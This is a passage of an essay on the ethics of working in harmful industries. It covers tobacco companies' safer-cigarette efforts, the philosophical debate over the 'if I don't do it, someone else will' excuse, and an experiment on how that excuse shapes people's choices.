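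In the study by Halttunen and colleagues, the four people who had retired or changed careers called most strongly for oil companies to change and were least inclined to think that profit and climate goals would align. They may have left because they already held these views, or found them easier to hold once they no longer depended on the salary. But they were also the most likely to question whether plans for a quick transition were realistic. Since they no longer had a job in oil to defend, their doubts suggest that current employees who say the change will be slow aren't simply making excuses.

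Wallis, a former Texaco employee, is on the core team of Life After Oil, a network launched in 2026 for oil and gas staff who are thinking of leaving. He writes that more than a quarter of the industry's workers are actively considering it. He doesn't give their reasons, and people also leave oil for better pay or a steadier job. Jeremy Leggett, a former oil geologist who founded a solar company, told him that talent is the industry's "lifeblood" and should move to clean energy.

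Leggett's plan works only if skilled people are hard to replace, and Antoine's works only if he in particular is. Both could be right about different parts of the same job, since an oil company may easily find another engineer to run its wells but struggle to find another who keeps arguing for wind farms. An employee who stays to make that argument should therefore ask how much of her week she spends on it and how much she spends getting the oil out.

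## Tobacco scientists who tried to make cigarettes safer

An *inside harm reducer* is someone who works in a harmful industry to make its product or conduct less harmful, such as an oil engineer who stays to argue for wind farms. Outsiders usually can't tell how much such people achieve. Tobacco is an exception, because lawsuits forced the American cigarette companies to hand over millions of internal documents. Outsiders can use these to compare what the companies' scientists hoped to do with what happened to their work.

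The scientists started with a reasonable idea. In 1953 the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours when they painted it on the backs of mice. If particular substances in the tar caused the tumours, a chemist might be able to remove them. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005), a legal study based on company documents, quotes earlier historians as saying that some of the companies' first research seemed to come from "a genuine concern" about health.

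### Research that avoided the main question

In 1961 a Philip Morris scientist, W. L. Dunn, drew up eleven proposals for protecting the company if someone proved that smoking caused disease. He suggested changing the temperature at which tobacco burns, finding substitutes for tobacco, and even warning smokers about "excessive indulgence", but he did not suggest finding out whether cigarettes caused cancer.

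Lawyers gave scientists reasons not to study how smoke affected health. At a 1966 meeting at American Tobacco, one of its lawyers said that if the company's scientists repeated Wynder's experiment, a jury would take this as an admission that the experiment meant something. The company would study the chemistry of smoke and leave its effects on health to others.

R. J. Reynolds experimented on animals in a laboratory that staff called the "mouse house", but closed it in 1970 after five years and laid off the scientists. One of them said the company did not want to collect information that might damage it. Company officials said an industry research council could do the work more efficiently, and a toxicologist whom Reynolds's lawyers hired in 1985 blamed poor management and overspending. Neither the scientist nor the toxicologist was neutral, since one had lost his job and the other was working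 for the defence. But Helmut Wakeham, a senior researcher at Philip Morris, had made the same complaint as the scientist when he wrote that fear of lawsuits kept the industry's experts from making what he considered a vital contribution to work on the health problem.

Companies applied this policy inconsistently, and several kept testing smoke on animals. Where they applied it, a chemist could remove a substance from the smoke but could not find out whether removing it made the smoke less dangerous.

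### How low-tar cigarettes failed

Low-tar cigarettes reached far more people than any other attempt at a safer cigarette. Heavy smokers get more lung cancer than light smokers, so it seemed likely that people who took in less tar would also get less cancer. But it was hard to know how much tar they took in.

The official tar figures came from a machine that takes puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals and traps the tar on a filter pad. The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001) dates this Federal Trade Commission test method to 1966. Manufacturers lowered the readings partly by making tiny holes in cigarette filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The average reading fell from nearly 40 milligrams of tar per cigarette in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s.

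People smoke differently from the machine because they are addicted to nicotine and try to get their usual amount. When the smoke is thinner, they draw harder, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes. David Burns, a senior editor of the government's main report on the subject, told CancerNetwork that drawing hard pulled in much more smoke than the machine recorded, and that the holes were exactly where smokers could block them with their lips or fingers.

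Suppose a woman smokes 20 cigarettes a day and gets 20 milligrams of tar and 1.2 milligrams of nicotine from each, for a daily total of 400 milligrams of tar and 24 of nicotine. She then switches to a brand that yields half as much of both when tested on a smoking machine. To get her usual 24 milligrams of nicotine, she has to take in twice as much smoke as the machine does, which brings her tar back to 400 milligrams. Her tar intake depends on how much nicotine she wants and on the ratio of tar to nicotine, which diluting the smoke does not change. Reynolds developed a cigarette with a lower ratio, but smokers disliked the taste.

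Burns helped edit the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually called Monograph 13. It concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health.

The brands probably did harm as well, by reassuring people who might otherwise have quit. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the major manufacturers in a fraud case brought by the US government. She found that the companies knew smokers used the claims for light cigarettes as an excuse for not quitting, according to the headings of her opinion listed in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings*. She also found that they knew smokers made up for nearly all of the reduction, and publicly denied it. She barred them from calling cigarettes "light" or "mild".

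Kessler's findings concern what the companies knew, and some of the engineers who designed the filters may have believed the filters made smoking safer. An engineer who judged her work by smoking-machine tests would have seen steady progress for decades.

Scientists outside the industry also believed in low tar. From the late 1960s the National Cancer Institute ran a programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette, and it invited tobacco companies onto the planning committee. *Science, industry, and tobacco harm reduction* (Parascandola, 2005) examines the programme as a case of industry scientists' involvement in public research. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history of a similar programme on tooth decay, the institute assumed that the companies wanted to sell safer cigarettes, and needed their expertise and factories.

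Gio Gori, who directed the programme, argued that if cigarettes had little enough tar and nicotine, people could smoke them in numbers that society could tolerate. This caused an outcry, and the institute eventually abolished his job. Givelber reports that Gori came to accept that smokers of low-tar brands took in more tar and nicotine than the machines measured. But in *Less Hazardous Smokes*, an article published by the Cato Institute, Gori still called it "undeniable" that manufacturers could produce progressively less hazardous cigarettes.

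### Liggett's XA cigarette

Scientists at Liggett & Myers, a smaller company, tried to destroy the carcinogens instead of diluting them. They added palladium, a metal used in car exhaust systems, and a nitrate to the tobacco so that harmful compounds would burn more completely. Tar from this cigarette, known as XA, caused far fewer tumours on mice. After more than twenty years of research, Liggett had a product it could sell, but it dropped the project around 1979.

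James Mold, Liggett's former assistant director of research, testified that management feared lawsuits because selling a safer cigarette would suggest that the old ones were dangerous and that Liggett should have replaced them earlier. He also said that other tobacco companies had put pressure on Liggett. *Did Tobacco Firms Squelch 'Safe' Cigarette?*, a news story reposted by the Media Awareness Project, describes how Joseph Greer, Liggett's general counsel, had a lawyer attend every XA meeting and collect the notes so that the company could refuse to produce them in court. In October 1978 Mold flew to a cancer congress in Buenos Aires as part of a plan to work out how to market XA, and Greer interfered with that plan too.

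The evidence of pressure from competitors is weaker. Lawrence Meyer, a former outside lawyer for Liggett, testified in 1998 that Greer had told him of a warning from a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, a rival. Greer had died of lung cancer in 1985, so he could not confirm this. According to another reposted story, the Media Awareness Project's *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, Meyer sometimes seemed unsure whether to call the warning a threat. Reynolds, which had tried putting palladium in a filter, said it stopped because commercial use would exhaust the world's supply within a year, but Mold disagreed.

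The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler accepted most of the government's allegations, but found that it had not proved its general accusation that companies kept safer cigarettes off the market. Nobody knows how many lives XA would have saved, either. It did well in a test on mouse skin, but that test does not measure heart disease or emphysema. Givelber doubts that a cigarette could ever have been both safe and popular, and thinks the lawyers' advice probably did not make cigarettes more dangerous. These points are a fair reply to the claim that lawyers suppressed a cure, but Liggett's decision also meant that nobody found out what XA would have done for smokers.

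### Reynolds's Premier

Premier had the support that XA lacked. In 1981 Gerald Long of Reynolds wrote a secret memo proposing a product that would look and taste like a cigarette and might even persuade government bodies to declare it safe. He later told staff that it was one of the most important projects of their careers. A heating element at the tip warmed the air that the smoker drew through the tobacco, which did not burn. The smoke was mostly water and glycerol, and it contained nicotine but not many of the usual carcinogens.

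Reynolds still maintained that nobody had proved ordinary cigarettes harmful, so its salespeople could not tell customers what Premier was for. Company lawyers told them to say that its smoke was "cleaner" and never to call Premier safer. If Reynolds would not market Premier as safe, one employee asked in a note, why "do we need to be killing ourselves to make it so!"

Premier went on sale in the autumn of 1988. By February, shipments were 95 per cent below the forecast, and Reynolds withdrew it at the end of that month. Smokers disliked its taste and found it hard to draw on. The American Medical Association and other health groups had opposed it and urged the government to regulate it as a drug. They had good reasons to distrust Reynolds, but Premier did produce fewer carcinogens than ordinary cigarettes. The company's refusal to admit the harm ordinary cigarettes did made it harder for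 outsiders to recognize how Premier differed from them.

### What the scientists and their employers said

William Farone spent eight years at Philip Morris trying to develop a safer cigarette. In 1994 he watched on television as the heads of the tobacco companies told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. He told the Washington Post Magazine (*Reengineering the Cig*, 1999) that in all his time at the company he never heard anyone deny that nicotine was addictive or that smoking caused cancer. People there discussed how smoking was involved in disease and how to reduce the risk.

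If Farone is right, he and his colleagues accepted that cigarettes were harmful and thought it was their job to reduce the harm. They were not disengaging from their standards by disputing it, as the industry did in public. Wanting to reduce the harm could be an honest reason for working at Philip Morris, but it could also keep a chemist there for years after she had good evidence that the company would not sell what she made.

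Not every scientist wanted reform. When British American Tobacco (BAT) considered admitting in 1980 that smoking was probably harmful to some heavy smokers, Reynolds's chief scientist, Frank Colby, tried to talk BAT's research director out of it. The reformers are also easier to find, because lawyers suing the companies looked for them, while scientists who retired content with their work had little reason to give interviews. Farone, Mold and the better-known whistleblowers Jeffrey Wigand and Victor DeNoble all gave their accounts after leaving their companies.

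The president of Lorillard testified that he would quit if someone proved that smoking caused cancer. Long, the company president overseeing Premier, said he would get out of the business if the evidence were conclusive and he believed it "in my heart and soul". A promise like this means little unless the person says what evidence would be enough. The companies' lawyers insisted that studies of smokers could never prove causation, and Long's promise also depended on his being convinced.

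After lawsuits and public condemnation in the 1990s, Philip Morris changed how it explained itself to its employees. *"What Is Our Story?"* (2015), a study of company documents by the public-health researchers Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, describes the change. Managers replaced the story employees had heard for years, about success in the market, with one about responsibility, and played down the contradictions between the two. Some employees could not reconcile the new story with the old one, or worried that being responsible would hurt profits. Others took the new story seriously and proposed radical ways of preventing teenagers from smoking, which the company did not adopt.

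Employers can give workers a positive identity, as the Friends of Coal campaign did for miners, but they can't fully control what workers do with it. The employees who made radical proposals were asking Philip Morris to live up to its own description of itself. Their failure suggests that this description was meant to change how staff felt about the company more than what the company sold.

### Heated tobacco and nicotine pouches

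Premier's basic idea is now a large business. Philip Morris International, which split from the American company in 2008, sells IQOS, a device that heats sticks of tobacco without burning them. It also owns Zyn, a brand of nicotine pouches that are placed under the lip and contain no tobacco leaf. The company says it wants to replace cigarettes, and in 2025 it earned about two-fifths of its revenue from smoke-free products, but it still sells around 600 billion cigarettes a year.

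The evidence for heated tobacco is better than it was for low-tar cigarettes, because researchers have measured what enters users' bodies as well as what enters a machine. A 2022 review by Cochrane, an independent network that assesses medical evidence, found 11 randomized trials of heated tobacco's safety. Smokers who switched had lower exposure to harmful substances than those who kept smoking. But tobacco companies had funded all 11 trials, the typical trial lasted about three months, and none tested whether heated tobacco helps people quit cigarettes. Lower exposure is good evidence of lower risk, but because cancer takes decades to develop, these trials can't show how much lower.

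American regulators have accepted some of the companies' claims. The Food and Drug Administration lets Philip Morris say that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but in 2020 it refused to let the company claim a lower risk of disease. In January 2025 it authorized the sale of 20 Zyn products after finding that they contain much smaller amounts of harmful substances than cigarettes. The company then asked to advertise Zyn as less risky than smoking, and the agency's outside advisers discussed the request in January 2026. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Federal Court Cases*, the court in Kessler's old case ruled in July 2023 that IQOS sticks count as cigarettes under her order, though the company may make the exposure claims the agency has authorized.

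Public health supporters of these products argue that smokers deserve to know about less dangerous ways to get nicotine. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* (2016) points out that even the 1964 Surgeon General's report noted lower-risk options. Opponents remember light cigarettes, and *Tobacco industry messaging around harm*, a study of company statements from 2011 to 2021, places the industry's harm-reduction language in the same history as "light" and "low tar". Opponents also fear that pouches will addict teenagers who would never have smoked. In 2024, 1.8 per cent of American secondary-school pupils reported using pouches in the past month.

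Both sides are partly arguing about how many people of each kind there are. Let the harm from smoking be 1 and the harm from the new product be *r*. Each smoker who switches completely and would otherwise have kept smoking avoids 1 − *r*. Each person who would otherwise have used no nicotine at all, either because they would have quit or because they would never have started, suffers *r*. If there are *S* switchers and *N* of these additional users, the product reduces total harm only if

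*S*(1 − *r*) > *rN*.

If the new product is a tenth as harmful as smoking, one smoker who switches offsets the harm to nine additional users. If it is four-fifths as harmful, it takes four switchers to offset one additional user. Light cigarettes were about as harmful as regular ones, so no number of switchers could make up for one person who would otherwise have quit. Many users of heated tobacco continue to smoke, and they don't count as switchers.

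Japan offers some evidence about *S*. IQOS reached different regions at different times, and researchers at the American Cancer Society found that cigarette sales in each region began to fall markedly around when it arrived. This suggests that heated tobacco replaced cigarettes there, though we can't tell from sales figures how many of the buyers would otherwise have quit. If *r* is as low as the exposure studies suggest, supporters have the stronger argument about smokers who switch completely. The case for selling flavoured pouches to young people who have never smoked is much weaker, since they have no cigarettes to give up.

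### When reducing harm from inside can work

A scientist who makes a safer product reduces harm only if the company sells it. Mold could not get a general counsel to approve XA. Premier went on sale because Long wanted it to, but smokers would not buy it. Laws can sometimes bring about safer products when insiders cannot. According to a 1983 British American Tobacco document, the industry's trade body had decided, because of liability, not to work actively on cigarettes that go out by themselves and so start fewer fires. New York began requiring such cigarettes in 2004, and every other American state had passed a similar law by 2011.

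Scientists also need to be free to publish, especially when the results are bad. If the companies had published what they knew about how people smoked low-tar cigarettes, the National Cancer Institute might have stopped recommending them years earlier. Philip Morris International now publishes much of its research on IQOS, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. This is an improvement, but independent scientists still need to run their own trials.

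Even a scientist who can publish and whose product goes on sale has little control over who uses it. Long's 1981 memo named two groups of customers for the future Premier: current smokers, and former smokers to whom Reynolds could again offer the pleasures of smoking. The chemists could lower *r*, but the marketing department would decide how hard to pursue former smokers.

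## "If I don't do it, someone else will": the argument and its premises

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that Britain could close its defence industry if it wanted to, but that the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes the remark as an example of how people justify dubious acts. It contains a factual claim, the *replacement claim*: if I do not do this, someone else will. The *replacement excuse* is the use of this claim to justify doing something one would otherwise think wrong. A missile engineer who used it would be arguing like this:

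1. If I decline the job, someone else will do it.
2. The result will then be no better than if I had taken it.
3. Only results matter morally.
4. So I may take the job.

Anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept the fourth. Butterflies and Wheels objects that even consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, can't support the excuse, because an act with a bad result is simply wrong. This misunderstands those theories. They compare an act with the alternatives, so they may permit an act whose bad result would have happened anyway.

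The philosopher Jonathan Glover thought consequentialists would find the excuse hard to answer, though he was broadly on their side. His 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003) discusses a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research although he wishes his country did none. If the excuse works for him, it seems to work for nearly anyone, including a hired killer or the chief torturer of the South African police, because somebody else will always be willing to do those jobs.

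### When small effects still count

People also excuse themselves by saying that their part in a large harm is too small to matter. Glover treated this excuse separately from "someone else will do it", because making hardly any difference is not the same as making none.

Sometimes a difference looks small only because the problem is huge. Someone who saves one person from a famine has still saved a life, even though the famine continues. Other effects really are tiny, and Glover thought that whether they count depends on the kind of threshold involved. An election has an *absolute threshold*, so one vote changes the result only if it makes or breaks a tie. Only then is the voter *pivotal*, meaning that her choice decides whether the outcome occurs. In a power shortage, each person who leaves a heater on may lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody notices, but these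 additions accumulate. Glover called the point at which people begin to notice such a harm a *discrimination threshold*.

For harms that build up in this way he proposed the *principle of divisibility*, which says that if a hundred acts like mine together cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. He defended the principle with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each taking one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. By the following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers lose their lunch again. Someone who counts unnoticeable harms as zero would have to say that the bandits did nothing wrong in the second raid.

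Glover was inclined to make an exception for acts that will certainly never add up to anything noticeable, as when only one person in the country ignores an appeal to save electricity. A student quoted in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) had a different worry, that although everyone in Los Angeles adds a little to the smog, showing that each share is above zero doesn't show that anyone is acting wrongly. That seems right about driving to work, but it is less reassuring for an engineer whose design decisions affect thousands of missiles.

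The principle of divisibility is a reply to an engineer who says that she only wrote a few thousand lines of the guidance code, but not to one who says that someone else would have written the same lines, because in that case the total harm is the same whether or not she takes part.

### How likely a replacement has to be

Suppose that the engineer would cause harm *h* in the job, and that the person hired in her place would cause *r*. Let *s* be the probability that the company finds such a person if she declines. Declining then leads to an expected harm of *s·r*, so accepting changes the total harm by

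*h* − *s·r*.

In the plain version of the excuse, she does as much harm as her replacement would. If *h* and *r* are both 100, accepting the job adds no harm when a replacement is certain, 10 when *s* is 0.9, and 50 when *s* is 0.5. Accepting can never reduce the harm. The plain excuse therefore shows at best that her choice makes no difference, and only if the company is certain to replace her.

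A stronger claim is that she would do *less* harm than her replacement. Suppose her harm, *h*, is 80 and her replacement's, *r*, is 100. Accepting then reduces harm if *s* is above 0.8. If *s* is 0.9, accepting reduces harm by 10, because 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10. The condition for cleaner oil producers had the same form, with *s* as the share of withdrawn oil that rivals replace.

Her work may also put her company ahead and lead a rival to speed up its own missile programme. If this extra competition causes harm *a*, accepting the job changes the total harm by *h* + *a* − *s·r*. If *a* is 15, accepting adds 5 instead of saving 10, and *s* would have to exceed 0.95 for accepting to reduce the total. Overestimating *s* can have the same effect even without extra competition. If she puts it at 0.9 and it is really 0.75, she adds 5 while believing that she saves 10.

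In its early days, the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It retracted this simple view in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), and apologized for having been slow to do so. It pointed out that a worker who appears to do a lot of harm still does a lot if the true effect is half as large. An employer may also fail to find anyone else at the same salary. O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, adds that the effect of taking a job varies between industries, partly because workers and employers respond more to changes in pay in some industries than in others. The same value of *s* therefore can't be used for missiles, petrol and cigarettes.

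The same article noted that employers usually hire their top candidate, who will probably outperform the next best. In a hospital this benefits patients, but in a harmful job it suggests that *h* is larger than *r*, since a better missile designer presumably designs deadlier missiles. To do less harm than the runner-up would, the designer has to use her skill for something other than what the company hired her to do, or persuade the company to change its goals.

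### The chain of vacancies

When a worker takes a job, the person she displaces will also work somewhere. In his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours criticized the "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker only with her immediate replacement. One choice sets off a chain of replacements, which Todd called the "Iteration Effect".

Suppose that Anna takes the missile job and Ben, who would have had it, goes to a drone company. He takes a job that Clara would have had, and Clara becomes a teacher. The chain continues until someone fills a post that would have stayed empty or someone is left without work. To find the effect of Anna's choice, we have to add up the differences at every step. If Anna does 20 units less harm than Ben would have done with missiles, but Ben does 15 more than Clara would have done with drones, the net reduction is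 5 units, before we count the effect of Clara's move to teaching.

A second chain starts from the job that Anna turned down. Glover noticed that a scientist who refuses weapons research can look for something useful to do, whereas the person who takes his place probably wasn't choosing jobs by their usefulness. If Anna would otherwise have designed medical scanners, Ben is unlikely to design them in her place. A reader's comment under Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a blog post criticizing the replacement argument, similarly noted that if an altruist takes a hitman's job, the hitman will not fill the altruist's place at a charity evaluator.

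Todd argued in his thesis that job-related consequences of this kind typically determine which career is ethically preferable. Three years later, he wrote in the 80,000 Hours article that the importance of replacement in a typical case is highly uncertain. The two views are consistent, but together they would leave applicants in a difficult position, because their decision would depend mostly on something they can't work out. An engineer can ask a company what it would do without her, but she has little hope of finding out what Ben and Clara would do.

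Glover thought the most promising reply to his scientist lay in the choice's other side effects. If the scientist joins, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he slightly discredits it, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such influences sometimes reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying makes others less confident. Glover called these *spirals*, and admitted that it is hard to tell where one will begin and that side effects don't always count against taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might influence nobody by refusing it.

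### Claiming to do better than the replacement

William MacAskill, a philosopher who was president of 80,000 Hours, defended some controversial careers in more detail in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could earn more as an engineer at a petrochemical company than anywhere else, and would give much of her pay to charity. The job is competitive, so if she declines, someone else will take it. That person would probably emit at least as much carbon dioxide and give far less away. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, wherever it comes from, so nobody is worse off if the total stays the same or falls, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill concludes that every one of the world's poorest people, if well informed, would ask Sophie to take the job.

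This argument depends mainly on Sophie's donations. A replacement wouldn't have made them, so she can do good even if she causes exactly as much harm as he would. An engineer who keeps her salary can argue only that she would produce no more carbon dioxide than her replacement. MacAskill sees no reason to think Sophie would produce more, but there is one if the company picked her because she was the better engineer.

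The argument also requires that the same people suffer either way. MacAskill accepts that this is often false. A trader who speculates in wheat makes different trades than her replacement would have, so she harms some people who would otherwise have been safe. He thinks her career can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater, though not if she kills 100 people to save 101. This defence suits oil better than weapons, because warming is a side effect of selling petrol, while missiles are designed to kill, and the soldiers killed by one engineer's missile might have survived another's.

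MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects to working for a harmful organization has to explain why Schindler acted admirably, and expects this to be extremely difficult. It doesn't seem so difficult, because Schindler held down production and rescued people whom another manager would probably have left to die, and a missile engineer who does her job well does neither.

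An ordinary employee who copied Schindler would also have trouble keeping up the deception. Glover considered a scientist who joins the weapons laboratory and works as slowly as he can without being fired. The scientist would have to deceive his colleagues constantly, and Glover doubted that he could confine the habit to work. He might come to feel disgusted with himself, however good his reasons.

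### If everyone reasons this way

The claim that someone else will do the job can become true because people believe it. Suppose ten chemists could make a new nerve gas, and all of them would prefer that nobody did. Each expects the others to accept the job, so each is willing to accept it herself. Any of them can then truthfully say that nine others are ready to replace her, but only because all ten believe it. If each had expected the rest to refuse, nobody would have made the gas.

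Glover did not think it helped to answer reasoning like theirs with the usual question, "What if everyone did that?" He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that for a consequentialist the description of an act has to include everything that affects its results. The question then becomes what would happen if every chemist accepted such a job whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, and nothing would change. Ignoring what others will actually do can also be dangerous. A state that disarmed because the world would be better if every state did so might be destroyed if no others followed.

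This is a good defence of a single chemist, who can't make the other nine refuse, but not of the ten as a group, who have brought about something none of them wanted. They could avoid it by agreeing to refuse together or by asking the government to ban the gas. A chemist who takes the job only because someone else would otherwise take it ought to welcome such a ban, even if it puts her out of work. If she opposes the ban, being replaceable was not her real reason. The same test applies to Blair's remark, because governments can negotiate limits on arms exports with one another.

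Some rivals would go ahead whatever anyone else did. If one of the ten is a fanatic, or works for a government that has already decided to have the gas, the other nine can't prevent the work by refusing, and the claim is true whether or not they believe it. The "better us than them" case for safety-focused AI companies needs at least one such rival, and anyone who makes it should be able to say who the rival is and how they know it would go ahead regardless. The physicists of the Manhattan Project thought they were racing a German programme that had already become a low priority. Even a determined rival may work faster once others join in, which is the harm *a* in the formula.

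Glover also considered what would happen if many people reasoned as he did. A critic might say that most people judge consequences poorly and tend to favour themselves, so they would use this reasoning badly. Part of his reply was that a person can consistently hold a moral view under which she should practise it in secret, as long as this seldom requires deception. MacAskill likewise cautioned that not everyone should follow his advice, since the world would still need charity workers and farmers. A company that teaches the replacement excuse to thousands of employees can't rely on a justification that works only while few people use it, though a lone scientist might.

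### Complicity and integrity

All the arithmetic so far depends on the third premise, that only results matter. Suppose a hitman is about to shoot a man, and you shoot the man yourself a moment earlier. The hitman was certain to act and would have caused the same harm, so *h* − *s·r* is zero. 80,000 Hours used this example and observed that most moral theories that look beyond consequences still count what you did as wrong. A person who takes part in a wrong is complicit in it, and is no less responsible because others were willing to do it.

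It is harder to say which jobs this rules out. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post objected that the replacement argument has no moral limit of its own, so a drug dealer could use it as easily as a banker. MacAskill had excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, partly because morally sensitive people would struggle to pursue them. The post's author answered that people who do terrible things usually think of themselves as good. In a comment below the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that a career is reprehensible if the work itself violates people's rights, and that replacement matters only where the harm is indirect. The author replied with the example of ten hitmen who each give their victim a dose of poison too small to kill him on its own. This shows that splitting up a murder doesn't excuse the murderers, but it isn't a serious problem for Chappell, who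 could say that all ten helped violate the man's rights. His test is harder to apply to an arms engineer, because the same missile may stop an invading army or hit an apartment block, and she may not know which when she designs it.

George, the chemist who has to decide about weapons work, comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). In the passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and he can't easily find a job. An older chemist offers to get him decently paid work in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. If George refuses, the laboratory is sure to hire someone who will do the research with greater zeal. On a utilitarian count of the consequences, George should accept, because he would do less harm than his replacement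 and his family needs the money.

Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, would have to tell George to accept the job. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he objected that utilitarianism makes George responsible for what other people do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep his integrity, which means acting on one's deepest commitments. If George must give up his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone keener applies for the job, it is hard to see how he was committed to opposing them.

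Williams accepted that results can sometimes decide what a person should do. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will let nineteen go if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but objected that utilitarians make the decision look too easy.

Glover was less sympathetic to people who want above all to keep their own hands clean, because others usually suffer for it. He thought we often admire someone for refusing and then conclude from this that the refusal was right. We can admire George's loathing of chemical weapons and still believe that he should have taken the job and slowed the research down.

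MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but denies that everyone considering a controversial career is in George's position. He argues that many people looking for work have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and that young people often haven't formed any deep moral commitments yet. This may be true, but it means that the people with the least reason to refuse are those who have thought least about the work. He also argues that a commitment can rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for a petrochemical company only because such work usually makes climate change worse. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her pay, integrity would require her to change her mind. MacAskill compares her with Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research.

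The second argument works for someone who cares only about the outcome. If George wants less chemical warfare, he is mistaken to refuse the job. But if his commitment is not to help make poison gas, he understands his situation, and MacAskill's argument does not show that he is mistaken. Engels is a poor comparison because he could earn money at the firm without betraying communism, whereas George's job would require him to work on the weapons.

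MacAskill also recognized that colleagues in such a job might gradually corrupt the person who takes it, so he suggested that she announce her plans publicly or even bind herself legally to donate. A public promise to donate is easy to check, but an engineer who promises to stay more scrupulous than her replacement can't offer similar evidence. The colleagues who help her feel better about the work may also change her idea of what being scrupulous requires.

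He has since helped to write a more cautious guide, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. In the vast majority of cases, it advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even for people who expect to do more good overall and think someone else would otherwise do the job. It warns that people tend to overestimate the benefits and should be especially careful when they stand to gain personally. It lists weapons development and research for the tobacco industry among the jobs it would probably rule out, and says that oil and gas might qualify. It still allows Schindler's case as an exception for emergencies. As a rough rule, it says the benefits should be about 100 times the harm, or two to five times if the harm is only a side effect.

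The engineer who causes a harm of 80 and prevents an expected 90 falls far short of either figure. MacAskill's earlier argument would give her a reply if the same people suffered whoever took the job, since her taking it would not make them worse off, but not if her missiles kill people whom her replacement's would have spared. With *s* still at 0.9, she would have to cut her own harm to 45, less than half of her replacement's, to reach even a ratio of two to one.

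## Experiments on when people use the replacement excuse

People may act on the replacement excuse whether or not it is sound. Economists have tested this by offering people money to do something harmful and varying whether someone else could do the harm if they refused.

### Mice for ten euros

For *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Each could take €10 and have mice gassed, or take nothing and try to spare them. They read how the gas worked and watched a video of four mice dying. Of these, 124 each decided alone about one healthy young mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each chose without knowing what the rest of the group chose. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one member took the money. Members who took it got €10 whatever the others did.

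Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. If being in a group made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. Every group had at least one member who took the money, so all the groups' mice died. (The mice were left over from breeding for research, and laboratories usually gas such animals, but the subjects learned this only afterwards.)

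The excuse therefore seems to have changed the choice of about one person in eight. The rest would have killed a mouse for €10 anyway or refused even in a group. The number of dead mice overstates the excuse's effect, because one willing person was enough to kill all eight mice. If group members had taken the money only as often as people deciding alone, the chance of all eight people refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1 per cent. Similarly, in an industry where one company can supply the whole market, one willing company is enough to cause the harm, even if nobody uses the excuse.

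Falk and colleagues explained the choices with a simple model. Let *p* be a person's estimate of the chance that she is pivotal, which here means that all seven others refuse. Let *c* be how much the deaths of the mice would trouble her, measured in units of €10. If she takes the money, she gains 1 and loses *c*. If she refuses, she still loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*, because someone else may have the mice killed. She does at least as well by taking the money if

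1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*)*c*,

which simplifies to *c* ≤ 1/*p*. If the deaths would trouble her as much as losing €40, her *c* is 4. She refuses when she decides alone, because *p* is then 1. In a group, she takes the money once she puts the chance that everyone else will refuse at 25 per cent or less. If the others expect this of her, their own *p* falls too, and more of them take the money. The ten chemists who each expected the rest to make nerve gas were in the same position.

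Using this model, the researchers estimated that only about 9 per cent of the subjects would have killed eight mice if deciding alone. At that rate nearly half the groups would have spared their mice, so the excuse may have increased the killing by more than the simple comparison suggests. But the estimate assumes that how much people cared about mice was unrelated to how pivotal they thought they were. That may not hold, because people who care about mice may well expect others to care too.

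### Whether people invent the belief

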